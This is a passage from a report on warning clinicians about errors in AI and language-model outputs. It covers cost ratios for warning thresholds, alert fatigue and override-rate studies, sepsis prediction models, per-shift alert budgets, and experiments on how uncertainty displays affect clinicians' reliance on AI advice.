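Results for other models are mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even as the stated penalty for errors grew. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which leading models refused more often as the penalty rose, though not by the right amount. When Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering, two barely improved, but a plain hint about refusing helped all four.

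Training can change this behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties for wrong answers, including on medical questions, and the resulting models differed in how cautious they were. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one adjustable model, but maintaining several models would be awkward for a hospital with several severity tiers. It is simpler to take a probability from the model and apply the threshold in ordinary software. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that applying a threshold to stated confidence afterwards improved results.

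### Where cost ratios come from

L/C is easier to estimate by asking clinicians how many needless checks they would accept to prevent one error, because few could say how many times worse a missed allergy is than a wasted minute. If a pharmacist would accept 50 false alarms for each wrong dose that someone corrects, L/C is 50. If clinicians act on only one in five correct warnings, it takes five correct warnings to correct one dose, so the pharmacist would accept only ten false alarms for each correct warning.

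Past choices also show how many times worse a person considers one error than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% but not if it were lower. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors weigh errors intuitively in the same way. They may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

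A range of reasonable thresholds is enough to begin with. The urologist quoted in Vickers and colleagues' 2016 paper sets his own biopsy threshold at a risk of about 10%. He would not go below 5%, partly because biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of men, and he cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

Language models can help rank errors by severity. Lei and colleagues derived error costs by showing model judges four questions at a time and having them pick the ones where a failure would matter most and least. On 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. That is good enough for a first draft, but clinicians should correct the ranking, and it does not show how many times worse one error is than another.

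If nobody chooses how to weigh missed errors against false alarms, the hospital gets the weighting implied by the model's default. With no stated weighting, the four models in Liu and colleagues' study wrongly labelled between 51% and 72% of the women without diabetes as high risk. A vendor's default doesn't reflect any particular hospital's priorities. A local safety committee should choose the weighting, and it should include patients, who are harmed most by missed errors, and the clinicians who will receive the warnings, who are burdened most by false alarms.

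The committee should then check whether a different ratio would change its decision. With 50 errors per 1,000 answers and one warning in five heeded, the example signal beats both simple policies for any L/C between about 12 and 430, so members can agree to use it even if they disagree widely about the ratio. With 10 errors, L/C has to be above about 62, so a committee that settled on 50 would switch the signal off, while one that settled on 75 would keep it. The committee should also check the effect of the heeding rate. With 10 errors and a ratio of 50, the signal becomes worthwhile if clinicians heed at least one correct warning in four.

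### A language model compared with intensive care specialists

A predictor can seem to have better judgement when it only has a different warning threshold. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive care specialists in Türkiye. The model and the specialists predicted which patients with a burst brain aneurysm would later suffer delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood flow to part of the brain. They used the same records of 216 past patients, first with data from day 1, then with day 3 added and then day 5.

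Sixty patients developed the complication. The table shows how many of them each assessor had rated as low risk, an error the researchers call false reassurance.

| Data available | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The model was no better than the specialists at telling the two groups of patients apart. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.75, and theirs were between 0.71 and 0.76. It gave less false reassurance because it rated fewer patients as low risk, including those who stayed well. Among the 141 patients who definitely did not develop the complication, it rated the risk as low in 30.5% of assessments, compared with about 53% for the specialists. The result was more over-triage, in which patients receive closer monitoring or more scans than they need.

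Over the three rounds, the model gave about 18 fewer false reassurances than the average specialist but rated unaffected patients above low risk in about 95 more assessments. Its caution is worthwhile if one false reassurance is more than about five times as bad as one case of over-triage. That seems likely for a serious, treatable complication, though staff on a unit with no spare beds might disagree. The specialists could probably have made a similar trade-off by lowering their thresholds. In an exploratory analysis by Ay and colleagues, the decision curves for the model and the specialists largely overlapped.

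The model's stated confidence averaged about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for incorrect ones, so it would not have helped identify mistakes. The study covers one hospital and excludes patients who died before day 5, so the balance could differ among the sickest patients.

A hospital cannot assume that a model will err on the side of caution. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergency cases.

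### Whether harms fit on a single scale

Many clinicians will object that a death and a wasted minute can't be measured in the same unit. In more technical terms, Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of abstaining is hard to define when its units differ from those of the cost of an error. The costs also fall on different people, and a patient harmed by a missed error gains nothing from the time saved by other patients' doctors.

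A warning threshold implies a ratio between the harm of an unprevented error and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody states it. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which introduced the method of that name, starts from the idea that the risk at which a patient would accept treatment shows how that patient weighs the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a hospital sets its warning threshold at 30% because that gives a manageable number of alerts. If clinicians heed every correct warning, the hospital is treating an unprevented error as only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If they heed one in five correct warnings, the ratio is about 12. A committee may find either ratio indefensible for drug doses, but someone has to calculate it before the committee can object.

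The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it does not show that the implied ratio reflects anyone's values, because the 30% threshold may reflect a shortage of staff. Net benefit assumes that people act on the threshold they have chosen. Vickers and colleagues accept that people do not always do so in practice, since an anxious doctor may order a biopsy despite a low predicted risk.

Adding up costs also hides who bears them. Two thresholds can have the same net benefit even if most of the errors missed under one are in pregnant patients. A hospital can first set limits, such as always showing allergy conflicts or capping the missed-error rate in each patient group, and then use the cost ratio to choose among the thresholds that meet them.

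## Keeping the number of alerts low enough to be read

The threshold formula treats each warning separately and uses a fixed value for h, the share of correct warnings that clinicians heed. That share may fall as the number of warnings grows, so a warning that is worth showing on its own can make the others less useful. Researchers have studied this problem for more than 25 years, first with drug alerts and later with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

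### The origin of the 49% to 96% range

Papers on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review of drug safety alerts, which van der Sijs (2009) reprinted in her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The review covered 17 papers, nine of which gave override rates. Both figures come from Boston. At a teaching hospital, the override rate for alerts about definite drug allergies rose from 49% to 73% over five years. In primary care, clinicians overrode 96% of alerts about drug interactions of medium severity.

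The same review included some lower override rates. Doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses. A Montreal study reported a rate of 35% for drug interaction alerts, but the review discounted that figure because the software counted some interactions in a separate category.

Later papers apply the range more widely. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) gives it as the override rate for alerts in general. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) states that clinicians ignore as many as 96% of alerts. But overriding an alert is different from ignoring it. A doctor who reads a warning about a drug interaction, keeps the prescription and orders a blood test to monitor the interaction has overridden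 the alert but still used it.

Recent override rates are often near the top of the range or above it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that clinicians at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports a 95% override rate across 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals.

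### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

A small number of badly designed alerts can cause much of the burden. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) surveyed alerts at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals for the first half of 2023. Of the 51.1 million alert events recorded, 92.7% were passive or never appeared on a screen, and about 3.7 million were interruptive.

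The researchers then counted overrides, leaving out drug interaction and drug allergy alerts. Of roughly 1,500 different interruptive alerts, eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest 75% of the time.

The most frequent alert prompted doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It fired 303,166 times in six months, and 99% of the time nobody acted on it. Doctors and pharmacists share that task, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because the problem list contained a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. A third, about infection precautions, became much more frequent in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking,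 although nobody had changed the alert's rules.

Fixing a few alerts could therefore remove a large share of the interruptions. This may not be easy, because four of the eight alerts that were frequent throughout the period existed to meet regulatory requirements.

### Overload and learned disregard

One explanation for alert fatigue is overload, where clinicians receive more alerts than they have time or attention to sort. The other is that they learn to disregard alerts. They might stop noticing an alert simply because they have seen it so often, which Ancker and colleagues call desensitization. Or they might have found that it is rarely useful and respond to it about as often as it helps.

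Ancker and colleagues compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to 2013. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians with more patients or visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. But those who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, while the others accepted 27%. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop.

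If receiving more reminders causes clinicians to accept a smaller share of them, adding reminders can reduce the total number they act on. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 accepted per visit, and with five to about 10%, or 0.49.

However, the study was observational, and low acceptance may partly explain the larger numbers of reminders and repeats, because a reminder that a clinician declines can return at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit the overload explanation.

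The evidence on desensitization is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found an early peak and decline for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But they also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

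Overload and low usefulness are harder to separate, because repeated alerts add to the number and are also less informative. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant reported no fatigue from the existing alerts because staff had stopped relying on them, so alerts can be disregarded without causing overload. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the number of alerts while keeping their accuracy the same, and then vary accuracy while keeping the number the same. None of these studies did so. The distinction matters because cutting the number of alerts should relieve overload, but only more accurate alerts can regain the trust of clinicians who have learned that most are wrong.

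### Overrides that are good decisions

Many overrides are correct, for example because the patient has taken the drug safely before or there is no good alternative. A high override rate therefore does not prove that clinicians are tired of alerts. In one study covered by van der Sijs's review, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of clinicians' overrides of valid alerts. Adverse events were uncommon, following 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides in three studies, and few were preventable.

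Other studies found more inappropriate overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Reviewers judged 32% of 496 overrides inappropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it does not represent all prescribers.

The reasons clinicians enter for overriding an alert are poor evidence of why they did it. In a study summarised by AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. Doctors at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

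The override rate can also be the same for a good alert system and a dangerous one. Suppose clinicians override 90 of 100 alerts and heed the other ten. If only those ten were correct, the clinicians made no mistakes. If 20 of the overridden alerts were also correct, they missed 20 real problems.

It is more useful to have reviewers judge a random sample of alerts, including those clinicians accepted, and report three figures: the share of alerts that were correct, the share of correct alerts that clinicians heeded, and the share of wrong alerts that they followed. The second figure estimates h. Heeding should include any sensible response, even if the software records an override. Reports should also include the number of alerts per clinician per shift, since there can be too many alerts even when they are accurate.

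### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts are the best-studied alerts that depend on a predictive model. Early treatment saves lives, but false alarms are common because most hospital patients never develop sepsis.

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The 2021 study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model raised alerts for 18% of them but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and its AUROC was 0.63. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

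Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the disagreement was over how to define the onset of sepsis, because Epic's analysis relied on billing codes. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Such a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, but those alerts give the doctors no new information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 comment, reports that the Epic model's accuracy was 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture.

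The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, can be tuned to a hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a cut-off chosen at one hospital could be badly wrong for another.

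The number of false alerts depends heavily on what counts as one alert. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the cut-off for hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the version without local tuning in two ways on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Counting each patient once gave six false alerts for every true one and an AUROC of 0.86. Checking the score every hour against whether sepsis occurred in the next eight hours gave 24 false alerts for every true one and an AUROC of 0.62. The hourly count is closer to what staff would see if the software showed every alert.

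Clinicians responded much better to TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins and the company Bayesian Health. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on its use in five hospitals, where it generated 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. In contrast, the October 2026 comment describes a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

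| System | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients or alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, 2021 study | 33% | 12% |
| Epic version 2, four health systems | 60%, set by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
| Epic version 2, Boston area | 62% | 14.5% |
| TREWS | 82% | 38% of evaluated alerts |

The table is not a fair comparison, because these studies defined sepsis differently and clinicians saw a TREWS alert before deciding whether to confirm it. Two design choices may still have helped TREWS. One version waited, at clinicians' request, for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which should reduce false alarms but gives less advance notice. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that the software also displayed the factors behind each alert, which the developers think encouraged adoption.

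*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. Medical Xpress (2022) gives a difference of 4.5 points for high-risk patients and notes that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health. Response times were not randomized. Clinicians may respond faster when the signs of sepsis are clear or the ward is well staffed, and adjusting for severity may not account for those differences.

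There is less randomised evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% without one. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reviewed 18 studies of various emergency department alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. A system with many false alarms can still be worth having if the condition is deadly and the response is quick.

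### Remedies and their results

Severity tiers are the most obvious remedy, but have had uneven results. At one hospital, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts and 53% of less serious ones. For drug interaction alerts, the rates were closer, at 85% and 93%. In Boston primary care, clinicians overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts and 85% of the least serious. When van der Sijs added severity to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. That could be good if the extra overrides were of trivial alerts. Tiers are probably more useful for deciding which alerts should interrupt clinicians than as another label to read.

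Alerts in lower tiers can appear without interrupting. The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed in Boston wanted flags that they could leave until later or clear in batches. This approach also suits a sepsis model. In Wong and colleagues' results, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, but only four to eight for each case that began at any later point in the stay. That may be too many false alarms for a pop-up but is reasonable for a watch list that a team reviews together, although there is a risk that nobody looks at the list.

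Suppressing repeats could remove more alerts than either of these. In Ancker and colleagues' data, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert the first time overrode it again in 99.9% of cases, so repeating it achieved almost nothing. For reminders the figure was 88%, so suppressing every repeat would also remove the roughly one in eight that succeeded after an earlier refusal.

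Masud and colleagues estimate that the Alabama hospital might safely suppress even more, between 52% and 70% of its drug allergy alerts. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. The lower figure is more convincing because it covers only patients who received the drug after someone had recorded the allergy. An earlier dose may be how the allergy was discovered. Even a later dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody has yet tested suppressing these alerts in practice.

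Muting repeat alerts based on time alone can be dangerous. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting sepsis alerts for eight hours after each one fired, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Early false alarms had muted later, correct alerts for patients who went on to develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but did not make them more accurate. It is safer to mute a repeat alert only while the facts behind it stay the same, and to let a new test result or a marked rise in the score trigger it again.

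Retiring weak alerts seems to help, but the usual measure, the override rate, exaggerates the benefit. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without paying any more attention than before. The pharmacists still save time, but to show that they have become more attentive, the hospital would need to compare their responses to the alerts it kept before and after the retirements.

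Hospitals also find it hard to agree on which alerts to turn off. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists about 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts and found little room to turn them off safely across the hospital. Staff in Khan and Schnipper's interviews described fear of criticism from accreditors, changes that took months, and safety committees that preferred too many alerts to too few. One member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

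### Which lessons apply to language model warnings

None of these studies tested warnings about a language model's output, but some of their lessons should still apply because they concern the number of warnings and how software delivers them. The detector in the Mount Sinai study flagged about seven claims per summary. If the software displayed every flag, a doctor with 15 patients would see about 105 a day, in addition to any other alerts. A few badly written rules could also produce most of the alerts, such as a rule that flags every diagnosis missing from an outdated problem list.

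Repeated warnings from a language model are harder to detect than repeated rule-based alerts. A rule-based alert has a fixed identity, so software can easily tell that it has fired before, but a language model may word the same warning differently each time it rewrites a summary. The software has to match the underlying claim and the evidence for it. If it mistakes a new warning for a repeat, it could hide a new error.

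The sepsis studies also suggest that when a model warns that a clinician's decision may be wrong, developers should measure how often the warning is correct and raises something the clinician had not considered. For example, a model might flag "possible pneumonia" mainly because the note already expresses doubt.

It is unknown whether the 30% drop per additional reminder that Ancker and colleagues found would hold for language model warnings. A mark inside a summary the doctor is already reading may be less disruptive than a pop-up, but it may take longer to resolve if the doctor has to search the chart. A well-written explanation could persuade clinicians to heed more correct warnings, more false ones or both. Sorting warnings into tiers is also unproven for language models, although AI Consult, the tool in Nairobi clinics, already does this with traffic-light colours.

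### An alert budget for each shift

An alert budget limits how many interruptive alerts a clinician receives in a shift, across all software. Khan and Schnipper note that the best number is unknown, so a hospital has to choose a starting number and revise it. They cite a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is about five seconds per alert, so a limit on time alone would not account for the effect on attention. A warning that sends the doctor back to the chart takes longer, so the hospital should limit the total time spent on alerts as well as their number.

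1. Count the interruptive alerts that each role already receives per shift, from every system. Record the busiest shifts as well as the average.
2. Agree on a limit with the clinicians who will receive the alerts.
3. Make room by repairing the most frequent alerts, suppressing repeats whose facts have not changed and moving minor alerts to a passive display.
4. Forecast how many warnings the language model would add at each possible cut-off, and choose one that fits the remaining room.
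5. Give the interruptions to the warnings that prevent the most harm, and show the others as passive marks.
6. Run the warnings silently for a few weeks, with nobody seeing them, and compare the number with the forecast. Khan and Schnipper's interviewees described silent tests of up to a month.
7. Give every alert an owner and a review date. Investigate any alert whose frequency doubles, which is the sign Al Wahsh and colleagues used to spot a change, and admit a new interruptive alert only if it fits the budget.

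Suppose a ward doctor receives nine interruptive alerts per shift and the hospital sets the limit at ten. Repairs and suppression remove three of the nine, which leaves room for four language model warnings. The doctor uses 40 model outputs per shift, and two of them (5%) contain a serious error. The table compares the two cut-offs from the earlier threshold examples.

| Cut-off | Warnings per shift | Correct | False alarms | Errors with no warning |
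|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 60% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Only the stricter cut-off fits within the alert limit, but it leaves 0.4 more errors per shift without an interruptive warning than the looser one. The safety committee can accept that, rely on passive marks for those errors, or remove more of the older alerts to make room for the looser cut-off. If it chooses the looser cut-off without removing older alerts, it should expect clinicians to heed a smaller share of all their alerts.

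Even with an average of 2.3 warnings, some shifts will have more than four, about 8% of them if errors and false alarms occur independently. The software should not hide a possible fatal overdose because the doctor has already had four warnings that day. The limit should be used to choose cut-offs in advance, and on a busy shift only the less serious warnings should move to the passive display.

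## Showing the warning so that clinicians act on it correctly

Even when warnings are rare, a clinician can respond to them wrongly, by deleting a true statement because it is marked or keeping a false one because the mark is vague. The clinician can also miss an error in unmarked text. Researchers have tested how the display affects these mistakes, but most of their experiments used other kinds of AI or recruited members of the public, so the results apply only partly to a doctor reading a language model's answer.

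### Design choices

In the earlier example, a model invented a chest X-ray appointment in Mrs Lee's discharge summary. A designer who wants to warn the doctor about it has several decisions to make.

| Decision | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Number, word, colour or range | "72% confident", "doubtful", an amber mark, "four to eight weeks" |
| Amount of text covered | Whole summary, one claim or one word | A banner, a mark on the X-ray claim, a mark on "six" |
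| Timing | Before or after the clinician's own judgement | With the draft, or once the doctor has reviewed it |
| Reason | None, or the finding that triggered the warning | "No X-ray booking found in the notes searched" |
| Next step | None, or one specific action | "Check the appointment system" |

Some ways of showing a warning suit only some errors. A range works for a dose or a date but not for an allergy. Timing matters most when the clinician must form an opinion, such as a diagnosis. When the model drafts a summary, the clinician may have no earlier judgement to protect.

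### Doctors who saw no sign of doubt

Automation bias affects doctors even after training. In the Pakistani trial described earlier (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026), errors planted in GPT-4o's advice lowered doctors' average score by about 12 points. If the whole drop came from the half of the cases with errors, the doctors scored about 23 points lower on those cases.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice bad advice once they see how their patients do. The study used 105 physicians and a simulated AI system that was not a language model. Each physician decided which of 60 invented patients should get a fictitious drug. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups.

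The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they treated 89% of the "high" group and 56% of the "low" group. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover and 14 of the 30 "low" ones, so the labels look right to anyone who counts recoveries without allowing for who received the drug. In a second experiment the drug did nothing, and the physicians didn't notice. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell them how reliable the labels were, so a warning might have helped. But a hospital can't count on clinicians to discover a model's weaknesses by using it.

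### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Doctors also ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, the dermatologists saw simulated AI advice on the same scale, such as 83% malignant, and could change their answer. They knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time.

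In 1,384 cases, the advice was right and the dermatologist's first answer was wrong. The dermatologists corrected only 139 of these answers (10%). When the advice was wrong and their first answer was right, they kept the right answer 86% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas copying the advice every time would have given 79%.

The display may be part of the reason. Küper and colleagues placed each piece of advice at a random distance of 15 to 25 points from the end of the scale, so the percentage didn't indicate which advice to trust. They also counted any final rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 50 on a malignant lesion got no credit. Still, the average dermatologist moved only about a tenth of the way towards the advice, and those with more experience relied on it less.

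### Pharmacists who saw the model's uncertainty

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice with and without displayed uncertainty. Thirty US pharmacists checked photographs of filled pill bottles against reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. An image classifier, not a language model, advised them on 100 of their 200 decisions. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a bar graph of the probabilities from 50 repeated predictions.

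The table gives the share of right decisions. A misfill is a bottle that contains the wrong drug.

| Classifier's advice | Decisions per AI group | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct fill | 900 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a misfill | 330 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject a correct fill (bad advice) | 240 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
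| Accept a misfill (bad advice) | 30 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | 1,500 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The graph seemed to help pharmacists catch misfills that the classifier had approved (83.3% against 76.7%), but that comparison used only two images. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the difference was 25 of 30 decisions against 23 of 30, which could easily be chance. The graph group also caught about 14 more of the misfills that the classifier had rejected, which is better evidence that the graph helped. But the group rejected about 46 more correct fills that the classifier had approved, which is why its overall accuracy was lower.

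Across all four situations, the graph group caught about 16 more misfills but needlessly rejected about 34 more correct fills. The graph was therefore worth showing if missing a misfill is more than about twice as bad as doing a needless second check, which it surely is.

That ratio depends on how common misfills are. They made up 24% of the bottles in the experiment, but Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. Suppose that lower rate applies, the classifier is right 98% of the time (close to its real accuracy) and pharmacists react as they did in the experiment. In 10,000 fills, the graph would then lead pharmacists to make about 480 extra needless rejections and catch six or seven extra misfills, or roughly 75 needless rejections for each catch. That may still be acceptable for a dangerous drug, but it is a much worse ratio than in the experiment.

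Pharmacists who saw the graph decided faster in every situation than those who didn't, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. However, the graph group was about seven years younger on average, which may account for some of the difference.

### Accuracy overall and confidence in one case

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether stating a model's overall accuracy helps. They asked 272 members of the public to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The advice came from a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, and was right in 32 of the 40 scored cases.

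| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Advice and the model's confidence in this case | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no advice, by between one and two right answers in 40. Both groups still scored slightly more than the 80% they would have got by always following the model.

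The researchers calculated the accuracy for similar people by training a second program on the model's mistakes. This program sorted people into groups and gave the share of correct predictions in each. A hospital could try something similar if it had enough labeled past cases.

Both figures could also mislead. Behzad and colleagues chose the eight wrong predictions so that half came with a low figure and half with a high one. Participants' odds of following a wrong prediction were 0.6 times those with advice alone when confidence was low, and 2.8 times when it was high. If 80% of people would have followed the advice alone, a low figure would cut that to about 70% and a high one would raise it to more than 90%. Accuracy for similar people had much the same effect, with odds ratios of 0.55 when it was low and 1.9 when it was high.

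*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which applies this experiment to physicians, states that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support that. In those cases, participants followed the wrong advice more often when shown this accuracy than when shown no figure, and the difference between showing accuracy and showing plain confidence was not statistically significant.

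General information about a tool did little for doctors either. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 US family and internal medicine physicians a series of short scenarios about MedAssist, an imaginary tool that recommends for or against treatment. They used a SMART vignette study, which assigns each part of the scenario at random in sequence. Some physicians read five sentences about the tool, while others read ten, which also covered where developers had trained it, on what data and how well it discriminated.

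The extra sentences did not significantly change the physicians' confidence in their decisions or their ratings of the tool's effectiveness after correction for multiple comparisons. Physicians who already knew or used AI rated the tool as more effective. Kim, Ryan and colleagues measured opinions, so their results don't show whether the information would help physicians catch errors.

### Marks on whole answers, steps and words

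In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) varied how much text each uncertainty mark covered. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw plain answers. The other groups saw either an uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or a red background behind uncertain words. Everyone could open links and search the web before answering.

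| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Word-level marks raised agreement with the model from 83% to 89% when it was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so the harm from the added trust offset the benefit.

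Showing step-level scores reduced outside checking. In the main analysis, participants who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw plain answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. If doctors did the same, a detailed display could make them less likely to open the patient's chart.

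The experiment does not isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the displays also differed in their signals and graphics. The word marks came from token probabilities, which depend partly on wording. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding what to check, but others called them "visual noise". Marking claims that the patient's record does not support might work better, but none of these studies tested that.

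### Wording and timing

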